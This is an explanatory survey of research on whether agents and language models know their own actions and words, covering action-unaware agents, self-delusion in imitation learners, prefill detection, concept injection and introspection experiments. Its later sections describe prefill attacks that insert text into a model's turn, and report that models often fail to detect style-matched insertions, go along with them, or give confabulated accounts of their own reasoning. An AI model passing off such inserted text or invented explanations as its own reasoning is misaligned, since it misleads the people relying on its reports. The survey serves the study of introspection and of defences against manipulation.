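If Carruthers is right, people have to work out even their own decisions from sensory evidence. It's hard to say what they lose by this, because nobody can give a person the missing information and see what improves. Engineers can make that comparison with artificial agents by building one program that records every action it takes and another that must infer its actions from what it senses afterwards.

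### With and without a record of the command

Suppose an agent isn't sure where it is. It holds a belief b(s), which gives the probability of each possible state s. It takes an action a and receives an observation o. If it has a record of the action, it predicts where that action should have taken it and then weights each possibility by how well it fits the observation:

new b(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

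Here s′ is a possible new state, the sum runs over all the old states, and ∝ means the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. *One Agent per Zone* (2026) uses this kind of update to control heating and ventilation.

An agent without a record has to consider every sequence of actions π that it might have carried out. It works out b separately for each sequence, as if it had taken those actions, and then updates the probability q of the sequence itself:

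new q(π) ∝ q(π) × P(o | π, earlier observations)

Its overall belief about where it is averages the separate beliefs, weighted by q.

Suppose a robot in the middle of a corridor commands its wheels to go left. The wheels slip 10 per cent of the time and carry it right instead. Its position sensor, which is correct 80 per cent of the time, now reads "right". If the robot has no record of its command, it initially assigns equal probability to having commanded left or right.

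| Probability that | Robot with a record | Robot without one |
|---|---|---|
| It is on the left | 69% | 20% |
| It commanded "left" | 100% | 26% |
| Its wheels slipped | 31% | 10% |

If the sensor is wrong, the record keeps the first robot from being misled. If the wheels did slip, the second robot has the better idea of where it is, but it attributes its position to a command it never gave. It also can't detect the slip, because an agent can notice a slip only by comparing what it commanded with what happened, so its estimate stays at the 10 per cent it started with.

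### Two small mazes

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (Torresan, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs in simulations. It used active inference, a theory that treats both perceiving and choosing actions as approximate probabilistic inference. Some of the theory's supporters think the brain needs no copy of its motor commands. They think it sends out predictions of how the body should feel, and reflexes make the body match them. If so, people resemble the agent without a record.

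The researchers ran ten agents of each kind in each task and measured how many reached the goal.

| | T-shaped maze | 3 × 3 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A tile in the left arm | The opposite corner |
| Length | 100 episodes of 4 steps | 180 episodes of 5 steps |
| Possible action sequences | 64 | 256 |
| All ten aware agents succeeded | From episode 33, with a few lapses | First in episode 37 |
| All ten unaware agents succeeded | From episode 36 | First in episode 38 |

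The abstract's phrase "at a severe disadvantage" refers to the information the unaware agents lacked. In performance, they were three episodes behind in the maze, with a few more mistakes overall, and one episode behind in the grid. The grid results are harder to interpret because both kinds of agent got worse after their first complete success. In some later episodes, fewer than half of them reached the goal, and the unaware agents had the sharper drops.

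The unaware agents caught up because the sequence of actions they had carried out usually explained their observations best. Torresan and colleagues found that both kinds of agent learned nearly identical models of how each action changed their position. The tasks also made the inference easy, because the agents could always see which tile they were on and an action in a given place always had the same effect. Once an agent had learned these effects, it could infer that it had moved left from finding itself one tile further left. The simulations had no equivalent of the robot's slipping wheels or unreliable sensor.

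The bigger problem was the amount of computation. Before the last move in the grid, an aware agent knew its first three moves and had only four sequences left to consider, while an unaware agent still had to consider all 256. Each extra move multiplies that number by four, and Torresan and colleagues say this growth currently keeps the design from working in larger simulations.

An agent can therefore act competently with only indirect access to its past actions, at least in a small world where each action leaves a clear trace. This counts against any argument that people must have direct access because they act so well, but it doesn't show that they lack it.

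### Doing nothing as a baseline

An agent that knows what it commanded may still not know what the command caused. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's flies dealt with this by subtracting the expected effect of their own movement from what they sensed. This doesn't explain how an animal learns what to subtract if it only ever senses the combined effect of its own movement and changes in the world.

Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, criticise the usual approach in robotics, which is to train the robot where little else is happening. They discuss a two-legged robot that learned to walk on flat ground. Its model of its own effects included the pull of Earth's gravity, so the robot would lose its balance on Mars.

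They propose that the agent compare each action with doing nothing, which they write as ∅. If x is what the agent observes now and X′ is what it observes next, the effect of action a is:

effect of a = E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(∅) | x]

E is the average expected result. Suppose a boat would drift three metres downstream with its engine off, but drifts only one metre with the engine in reverse. The engine has put the boat two metres upstream of where it would have been, although an onlooker sees it moving downstream.

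The agent can't act and do nothing at the same moment, so it has to estimate one of the two results. Wilkins and Stathis trained a neural network to predict how the scene would change after each action, including no action. The network's prediction for doing nothing gives the outside influence, and the agent subtracts it from the prediction for the action it took. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, the method correctly counted gravity as an outside influence. In the video game *Freeway*, it separated the movement of the chicken, which the agent controls, from that of the traffic.

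In a harder test, the agent was on a platform that turned at random while the agent turned its own view. When the two turned in opposite directions, their effects on the image largely cancelled out, but the network still estimated each of them. The platform's colour helped the network by indicating which way the platform was about to turn.

The method assumes that outside influences are the same whatever the agent does, which is doubtful when other people or machines react to the agent. It also treats inaction as having no effects of its own. Corcoll and Vicente had objected that doing nothing has effects, and Wilkins and Stathis reply that these belong to the environment. That works well for keeping a pole upright, but when a driver does nothing at a bend, it is hard to attribute the outcome to the road.

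More importantly for access, the agent has to know which action it took and when it took none, so the method depends on a record of actions and can't replace one. *Do-JEPA* (2026), which uses the same comparison in a newer kind of predictive model, adds that accurate prediction isn't enough either. In its artificial test, the model with the smallest errors didn't represent where an action enters the scene. A model can predict recorded events well and still identify the wrong cause, particularly if a hidden factor influenced both the action and its outcome.

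### Mistaking one's own guess for an expert's

Hidden factors cause a different error in sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it, as language models do. A sequence model trained on recordings of an expert can act by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do next. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that such a model can then treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

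Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. An expert with inside information picks the right box 90 per cent of the time. The model has learned from the expert's picks but doesn't have the information behind them, so when its turn comes it picks at random, and happens to pick A. If it reads this pick as the expert's, Bayes' rule gives:

P(prize in A | expert picks A) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

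But the model would have been just as likely to pick A if the prize had been in B. The correct calculation is:

P(prize in A | do(pick A)) = (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The notation "do" marks an action the agent chooses itself, rather than one it observes and can learn from. Without it, the model treats its own coin toss as evidence and raises its confidence from 50 to 90 per cent. In the original example from Ortega and colleagues, the expert is never wrong, so the model becomes certain.

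Unlike the robot, this model has a record of what it did, because its pick is in the series. But it doesn't account for the pick being its own and therefore containing none of the expert's information.

The error can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. From these figures we can work out how one pull should change the odds that the pulled arm is the best, compared with any other arm.

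| Result of the pull | Model treats the pull as the expert's | Model treats the pull as its own |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | Odds × 18 | Odds × 3 |
| No payout | Odds × 2 | Odds ÷ 3 |

In the first column, even a pull that earns no reward doubles the odds in favour of that arm, because the supposed expert's choice outweighs the result. In one of three simulated runs where the model treated its pulls as an expert's, it pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although it was rewarded only five times. When the model treated its pulls as its own, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs are weak evidence, but the arithmetic explains their results.

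Ortega and colleagues conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". This is too strong for people, who forget things. A woman who finds that she has marked a date in her diary can reasonably infer that she had a reason, even if she no longer remembers it. Unlike the model's random pick, the mark holds information that she once had and has since lost.

The error doesn't arise if the model can see everything the expert sees. Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues suggest letting the model act while an expert says at each point what he would have done, so that the model learns what to do after its own choices as well as after the expert's. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) cites a proof that sequence models trained while acting can eventually match an expert who has private information, whereas those trained only on recordings of the expert can learn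 misleading patterns.

A model can also learn from its own attempts, which can correct what it expects of its actions without making it much better at the task. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten settings were always the same, but the last five changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. The model learned to expect that the lock would open after its own guesses, as it had after the experts' moves. After further training on games it had played itself, a measure of this false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

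*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this error from causal confusion. A self-driving program that can see the dashboard may learn to brake whenever the brake light is on, because the two went together in the recordings. The light is on because the car is already braking, so the program treats a result of its last action as a reason to repeat it.

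### Do language models make this mistake?

Ortega and colleagues argue that a language model can make the same error, because it learned from text whose writers often knew things they didn't write down. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that lacks the name of a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so once the model has written the name, it may treat its guess as fact and build on it.

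Several experiments show that models' earlier answers influence their later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their history contains more of them, and that larger models are no less prone to this when they answer without reasoning first. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that failed attempts in the text lowered the performance of 11 models on reasoning tasks by 10 to 20 per cent, and that the new attempts contained errors similar in structure to the earlier ones.

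These results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. A model may repeat an error because it continues patterns, even if it doesn't treat the error as true. Cheng and colleagues found that neither outside feedback nor a successful check by the model itself removed the effect. If a model correctly identifies an attempt as wrong and still makes a similar mistake, false evidence probably isn't the whole explanation.

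Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, comes closer to isolating the effect of a single answer. He put "Yes" or "No" in a model's turn as its answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed its answer to another, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The second answer shifted in all 22 models he tested. Removing one pattern from a model's activations (the numerical states inside the network) eliminated at least 83 per cent of the effect.

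The shift resembles the error in the box example, since the inserted answer carried no information about chess, but it may have been justified in the main version of the experiment, where Armstrong asked the models to answer as a randomly chosen adult taking a survey. Someone who calls chess a sport may well be more likely to call it physically demanding. If so, the first answer was legitimate evidence about the person the model was playing. Armstrong also used a prompt for a helpful assistant, where this justification is weaker.

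Every model tested in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) corrected some of the errors that researchers inserted into its reasoning. Success rates still fell by an average of 78.1 per cent in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and by 41.7 per cent in most larger ones, but the reasoning model R1 recovered much better. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the usual methods of turning a language model into an assistant, which include training on its own outputs, should reduce the error, though they tested only small models playing games.

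A better test would show a model the same answer twice, once as its own earlier, uninformed guess and once as an answer from someone who knows. A model that avoids the error should give no weight to the guess and considerable weight to the informed answer. To do so, it would need to recognize which words were its own and use that information when judging what is true.

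## Can a language model tell its own words from words inserted for it?

A language model has difficulty recognising its own words because it receives them back as text, and anyone running the model can insert other words into its turn. This inserted text, called a prefill, resembles the false words that Lind and colleagues played into speakers' headphones.

### What a model has to go on

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, which the model then uses to compute the next probabilities. An experimenter can change a token before the model receives it as input, as *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) explains.

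Suppose a model gives "grey" a probability of 0.7, "green" 0.2 and "blue" 0.1, and the program draws "green". The network did not select "green", so the model gets this information only when the word comes back as input. Its access to which word was drawn is therefore indirect, even in the causal sense. A typist's brain, by contrast, sends a command for a particular key.

A model could still have direct access to what it was about to write. It stores some of its activations for each token and can use them when processing every later token. If someone inserts "green", the activations stored just before it may show that "grey" was more likely. So the model can judge whether a word is its own by rereading the text and working out whether it would have written that word, or by using the stored activations that reflect what it was going to write.

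Neither method reveals who put the word there. The activations depend only on the text so far, so they are the same whether the program drew "green" or an experimenter typed it. The most a model can use is how likely it was to write the word. If half the words are insertions, p is the probability the model gave the word, and q is the probability that the experimenter would insert it, then:

P(inserted | word) = q ÷ (p + q)

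Suppose the experimenter picks at random from 50 words, so q is 0.02. A word is then 95 per cent likely to be an insertion if the model gave it a probability of 0.001, but only 6 per cent likely if the model gave it 0.3. If the experimenter chose words with the same probabilities as the model, q would equal p, and no model could do better than guess.

### Scarves and rowboats

Cetoli tested whether models comment on a change that nobody has told them about. While 19 openly available models answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". Over the next eight tokens, all 19 models were less confident in the words they chose than they were in untampered answers.

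The models remarked that a word was out of place in between 1 and 46 per cent of replies, depending on the model, but said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1 per cent overall. Sometimes they treated the word as their own mistake. One model correctly answered that a week has seven days, found "Rowboat" in its answer, and explained, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.'"

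This reply resembles those of Lind's speakers, who corrected aloud a word they hadn't said. But the experiment made it hard for models to identify insertions, because nobody asked about them and the program kept replacing words in the models' comments. Most replies became incoherent or kept returning to the odd word. A misplaced "scarf" makes any text harder to continue, so the drop in confidence isn't evidence that a model recognised the word as not its own. To show recognition, Cetoli would have had to compare this drop with the one caused by the same odd words in someone else's text.

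### "Did you mean to say that?"

In one experiment from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, models read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but the experimenter replaced each answer with a random word, such as "bread". The experimenter then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The models usually said it was an accident. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models he tested.

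Lindsey then tried to make them accept the word through concept injection, adding the activation pattern for "bread" to their activations while they processed the original sentence. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the inserted word less often after this. Injecting the pattern for an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting the right pattern after the inserted word, during the follow-up question. Timing mattered similarly in Wegner and Wheatley's shared-pointer experiment.

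Models that accepted the word also invented reasons why it had come to mind. In one case the reason was so strained that the model then withdrew it.

If the model had judged the word only by rereading the text, changing its activations should have made no difference. Lindsey concludes that Opus 4.1 checks the word against its earlier predictions, which he calls its prior "intentions". He also notes that the model could be doing something between recalling a finished prediction and working it out again from the raw text, because it can draw on any stage of its earlier processing.

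That range allows a less striking explanation. The injected pattern may have made the sentence seem related to bread. When asked about its answer, the model could then have worked out afresh that "bread" was a natural thing to say. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection hadn't garbled the words, but the model could still have misunderstood them.

On either explanation, information from before the word reached the report internally. The experiment therefore supports direct access in the causal sense, but only to what preceded the word, which may have been a plan or just an interpretation of the sentence. It also shows that such access can mislead, since the injection led models to claim inserted words as their own. Lindsey used few prompts, and the effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

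*Latent Introspection* (2026) adds that stored traces of an injection can affect a model's report even after the injection has stopped. When the prompt explained how such detection might work, a model detected 39.9 per cent of earlier injections, with a false alarm rate of 0.8 per cent.

### Greater certainty after its own words

Concept injection puts a model in a state it would never normally be in. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition in ordinary processing. They measured how uncertain a model is about the next token, using its entropy:

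H = −Σ p ln p

The sum is over all possible next tokens, and the result is in units called nats. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.80 nats, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give only 0.11 nats.

G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower when a model continues its own text than when it continues other text. Some of their comparisons exaggerate the effect of authorship. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web pages, but web pages also differ from chat answers in subject and format.

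In a fairer comparison, five models from different companies answered the same 20 prompts and then processed one another's answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The gap between its own answers and the others' was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

The effect seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. G. and Lindsey compared one model's entropy on its own text with its entropy on other models' text throughout its training. The model was OLMo-3 32B.

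| Stage of training | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without chat formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Then imitating example answers | Lower entropy | Higher entropy |
| Then learning which answers people prefer | Lower entropy | Lower entropy |
| Then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower, with a larger gap | Lower, with a larger gap |

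It is surprising that the difference appeared so early, because the second and third stages didn't train the model on text it was producing at the time. Apparently, a model doesn't need to be trained on its own output to respond to it differently. G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training makes a model more confident as the assistant, so its own answers contain fewer surprises, which makes it even more confident.

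They tested part of this explanation by adding a single token to a fixed text and measuring the entropy before (H) and after (H′). If S is the surprise of the added token, meaning −ln p, the results roughly fit a straight line:

(H′ − H) ÷ H ≈ a × (S − H) ÷ H + β

When a model samples from its own probabilities, a token's surprisal S equals the entropy H on average, so the first term averages to zero. Entropy rises after a token that is less likely than expected and falls after one that is more predictable. The constant β was close to zero without chat formatting but strongly negative with it, so in a chat the model became more certain even after a token that was no more predictable than usual. G. and Lindsey also found activation patterns that represent surprise. When they pushed the model's activations towards high surprise, its entropy rose.

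Models also seem to settle on a topic before they write anything. After a prompt such as "Think of a food", a post-trained model chose the same food in more of its 50 attempts than the version without post-training did. Starting its answer with a different food raised its entropy afterwards. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the heading, the figure and the later discussion all agree on a rise.)

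A model could recognise its own words only by how predictable it finds them, so this can count as recognition even if the model is simply responding to predictable text. The surprise signal compares an internal prediction with a word that has come back as input, much as the brain is thought to compare a predicted movement with sensory feedback. The model's access to the prediction is therefore direct in the causal sense, but its access to the word is not. Like the slowing of Logan and Crump's typists, the signal shows that information affected behaviour, but not that the model could report that information.

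### Swapping the stored question

G. and Lindsey therefore also asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. For each of eight topics, they used a vague prompt ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and a specific one ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). After the model had answered one prompt, they replaced the activations it had stored for that prompt with those for the other, without changing the answer.

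| What the model had done | Verdict before the swap | Stored prompt after the swap | Verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen a food freely | Not prefilled | "Describe haggis" | Prefilled |
| Continued an inserted opening about haggis, after "Think of a food" | Prefilled | "Describe haggis" | Not prefilled |

The first kind of swap produced a false alarm in all eight topics, though the researchers had to try making it at different moments. They tried the second kind on the five topics where a short prefill reliably aroused suspicion. Before the swap, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the fifth.

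G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intention with the prompt and later compares it with the answer. The swap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the stored activations are also the model's only access to what the user asked. After the swap, it was as though the user had asked about haggis and the model had written about pizza. Whatever the model had planned, any reader would find that answer suspicious and one that began with haggis normal. So the experiment shows that the verdict depends on stored activations, but not that it depends on a plan.

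Before the swap, Llama often rejected "haggis" as its answer to "Think of a food", although a reader who knew nothing about the model's habits would have little reason to doubt it. Llama had either stored a different choice or worked out again what it would have chosen.

### Why the two kinds of recognition differ

The entropy effect builds up as the model processes each token. The model's stated verdict seems to depend on a comparison that it makes only when it needs one, because the swap could reverse the verdict even after the answer was complete, just before the model assessed it.

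The verdict might still have relied on the surprise signal, so G. and Lindsey split the effect of the swap into two parts. At each layer, they calculated how the swap changed the information the model drew from its stored activations. They added back only the part of that change along the patterns for surprise and entropy, and the verdict did not change. When they added back only the rest, the verdict flipped as it had with the full swap.

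This is good evidence that the swap didn't work through the surprise signal, but surprise could still influence a verdict in other circumstances. The late swap didn't change the activations for the answer, including any record there of how surprising each word had been, so that record could still have been used.

The separation makes sense if the two processes track different things. Surprise measures how unlikely each word was given the words just before it. An inserted opening may contain only one or two surprising words, and the rest follows naturally. To tell whether someone inserted the opening, the model has to compare the whole answer with the question or with what it would have said. That comparison looks more like inference than immediate knowledge. Neither kind of recognition therefore supports direct access in the stronger sense.

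### Indie games or blockbusters?

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models can identify prefills without anyone altering their activations. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions about preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. They put each question to a model in seven wordings and kept the questions on which it always made the same choice. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice and let the model continue. Finally, they asked the model whether it had generated all of its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

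The insertion went into the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer, or an earlier turn. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 34, 35 and 9 per cent of these insertions respectively. It never reported its own text as inserted, so its reports of insertions were reliable even though it missed most insertions.

In the main experiment, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, in a separate conversation where the researchers told it which side to argue. This makes the low detection rates less surprising, because the text was already close to the model's own style.

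The detection rates also depended on how the researchers asked. Opus 4.5 did much better when they let it reason before answering, or described how prefills work and what signs to look for. At best, it caught 95 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning. Rates were lower when the question didn't mention prefill attacks. So a missed insertion doesn't show that the model lacked the information to catch it, just as a "no" in Pereira's experiment didn't show that the participant lacked the relevant information. But the improvement isn't evidence of an internal route, because someone reading only the text would also catch more insertions if they had time to think and knew the signs.

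### Changing course without objecting

Wang and colleagues separately recorded whether the model resisted the insertion by returning to the choice it normally made. The table gives the results for Opus 4.5 as percentages of trials. The paper reports the middle two columns, and the other two follow from its overall rates.

| Where the insertion went | Disowned it and resisted | Disowned it but went along | Resisted without disowning it | Neither |
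|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 23 | 11 | 25 | 41 |
| Opening of the answer | 7 | 28 | 12 | 53 |
| Earlier turn | 5 | 4 | 28 | 63 |

Whether Opus 4.5 disowned an inserted text often didn't match whether it resisted the text's argument. When the insertion opened its answer, the model usually went along with the argument, even on trials where it later said the words weren't its own. When the insertion was in an earlier turn, the model often went back to its usual choice but still claimed the earlier words, sometimes explaining that it had had second thoughts.

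Resistance is therefore poor evidence that a model recognises an insertion. A model that prefers indie games may return to them because it still prefers them, whoever wrote the case for blockbusters. Models were far less likely to depart from inserted text when it argued for their usual choice, which supports this explanation. Whether Opus 4.5 disowned the text depended much less on which choice it argued for.

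Resistance to inserted text and recognition of it diverged further on questions about ethics and the model's own conduct. With insertions in its reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49 to 87 per cent, but its accuracy at telling inserted text from its own fell from 67 to 53 per cent, where 50 is chance. One inserted turn contained the claim that it was wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 rejected the claim but treated it as its own mistake, remarking that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

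### Style, success and hidden tags

Wang and colleagues then had other models reword the inserted text without changing its argument. This raised the odds that a model would disown the text nearly fivefold for Opus 4.5 and more than twentyfold for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Google's Gemini 3 Flash showed no such effect. Rewording made little difference to whether models resisted.

Making the style of the insertions more familiar reduced detection. When the researchers gave the model writing the insertions five examples of how the tested model normally answers, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34, 35 and 9 per cent to 6, 0 and 0 per cent. The formula predicts this, because the closer an insertion comes to what the model would have written, the less there is to detect.

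Some models missed even obvious changes of style. DeepSeek V3 disowned none of the 2,076 insertions written all in capitals. Google's Gemma 3 27B disowned 1 per cent of these but 96 per cent of those written in a babyish internet dialect. The researchers caution that such extreme styles may lead a model to play a role.

In longer transcripts of models fixing software, Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Wang and colleagues call this a success bias and suggest that the models may be confusing authorship with credit. It could also be a sensible inference, since a model that usually solves such problems has some reason to doubt that a failed attempt was its own. Either way, the answer doesn't come from a memory of having done the work. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided this bias, but only by disowning nearly every attempt, including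 most of its own successes.

Opus 4.5 also picked up an unintended clue from hidden formatting tags that the researchers' software had added to GPT-5.2's messages. It mentioned the tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and removing them changed how often it claimed authorship. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own work from other models' fairly well in the software transcripts but was close to chance in ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 did better in the chats.

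Another reader could also find style, success and formatting in the text. These experiments are good evidence that some models can judge authorship better than chance, but they don't support direct access in either sense. Wang and colleagues didn't look inside the models, so they can't rule out that stored plans contributed.

### Does a model know its own writing best?

A model that only rereads its text could still have privileged access if it had better information about its own habits than others did. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four openly available reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers altered half of the chains and warned the models that this might have been done.

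The models' answers about whether a chain had been altered were generally only a little more accurate than chance, and the difference often wasn't statistically significant. This was true even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the chain or replaced all of it with another model's. Without the warning, the models' accuracy was at chance.

In the most relevant comparison, the researchers used chains written by a different model and altered half of them in the same ways. None of the four models was significantly better at detecting changes to its own chains than to the other model's. Napa and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models were spotting oddities in the reasoning and had no special understanding of how they reason. The details fit this explanation. When told that an irrelevant step had been inserted and asked to locate it, the models succeeded between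 42.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time, but they almost never found where a step had been deleted or reworded.

The entropy results seem to suggest the opposite, since each of the five models was most certain when processing its own answers. The two findings are compatible if a model processes its own words differently from other text but makes little use of that difference in its reports. G. and Lindsey's evidence that the processing difference and the reports depend on different mechanisms makes this plausible, but they studied chat answers from older models, while Napa and colleagues studied chains of thought. Someone would have to measure both in the same model on the same text to be sure.

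Newer models may do better. Wang and colleagues also tested 14 models on conversations in which they had replaced some of the assistant's turns. Every model saw the same existing conversations, so even the original turns weren't its own words. Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80 at telling replaced turns from original ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that it can spot a turn that doesn't belong in a conversation, which an attentive outsider could also do. Napa and colleagues suspect that the most capable commercial models would be best at detecting changes to their own reasoning, but outsiders can't prefill that reasoning through the companies' software.

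## Can a language model report the processes behind its outputs?

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59, but when asked how, it describes the method children learn at school, which it doesn't seem to have used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports two paths running at once inside the model, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out its last digit.

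| Part of the sum | What the researchers found | What the model said it did |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | A memorised rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5 | Added 6 and 9 to make 15 |
| Size | An estimate that the sum was near 92 | Carried the 1 and added the tens |
| Answer | The number near 92 that ends in 5, which is 95 | 95 |

Both methods give 95, so the correct answer doesn't support the model's explanation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. Anyone who knew how schools teach addition would have given the same explanation, just as Nisbett and Wilson's observers gave the same reasons as their participants. The tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so it provides better evidence that the two paths exist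 than that the model never carries a digit.

### Two standards for introspection

Comșa and Shanahan call a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* also requires privileged access, meaning that the model has better access to the state or mechanism than a third party with no more computation and no special knowledge of the situation.

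The model's account of how it did the addition fails both standards because it is inaccurate. Gemini's correct report that its sampling temperature was low meets only one of them. It passes Comșa and Shanahan's test because the low temperature caused the consistency from which Gemini inferred it, but it fails the stricter test because anyone could have made the same inference. Song and colleagues compare this to a researcher who takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly say that she has a fever, but few people would call that introspection.

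Song and colleagues also show that a model's own text can easily mislead it about its temperature. They asked four models to write a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, and their answers matched the real settings no better than chance.

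*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* adds a requirement that the model recognise its state before describing it. Suppose researchers alter a model's activations so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because the alteration made that word likely. The sentence would be true, but the model might not have recognised anything before it wrote "love".

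### Detecting an injected concept

To test for such recognition, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their processing, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To make the injection for "bread", he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations after the same request about other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations at one of its layers, the successive stages of its processing. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported detecting something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

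With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. The released models had essentially no false alarms, with none in 100 trials without an injection. (A result of zero in 100 still allows a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.)

Lindsey tested whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes. He made the same injections while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and the number of yes answers didn't rise. The injection may also have led the model to claim a detection as an excuse to mention bread. Opus 4.1 still detected 18 per cent of injections when he invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

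Failures were more common than successes. After an injection of "ocean", one response denied that the model had detected anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the concept had affected the wording even though the model didn't report it. Successful reports also included details that nobody could check, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense". The ability depended heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised one.

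### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large, openly available models, Qwen and Llama. Neither model gave a false positive in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injections detected, at the best layer for detection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
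| Concept named correctly, at the best layer for naming | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whichever concept was injected. If they had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detected that something was unusual but not what it was. On this view, a model says "bread" because the injection makes that word more likely, much as in the example about love.

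Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers placed the injected word in the model's earlier turn, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 points. When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, Qwen named the concept much less often. If correct naming comes from the injection itself, Lindsey's requirement that the model name the concept adds little evidence of access.

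The detection rates include some false agreement. At one of the settings where Qwen did well, the injection also led it to say, 29 per cent of the time, that it felt as though it had hands. It agreed in 16.3 per cent of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen detected its own injections more often than this, so false agreement can't account for the whole effect at that setting. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

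### Is an unusual state enough?

In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also put the model in an unusual state, so a model could get every trial right by detecting only that something was unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* separates injection from unusualness by adding trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported injections in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. They seem to have been reporting unusual states, whatever the cause.

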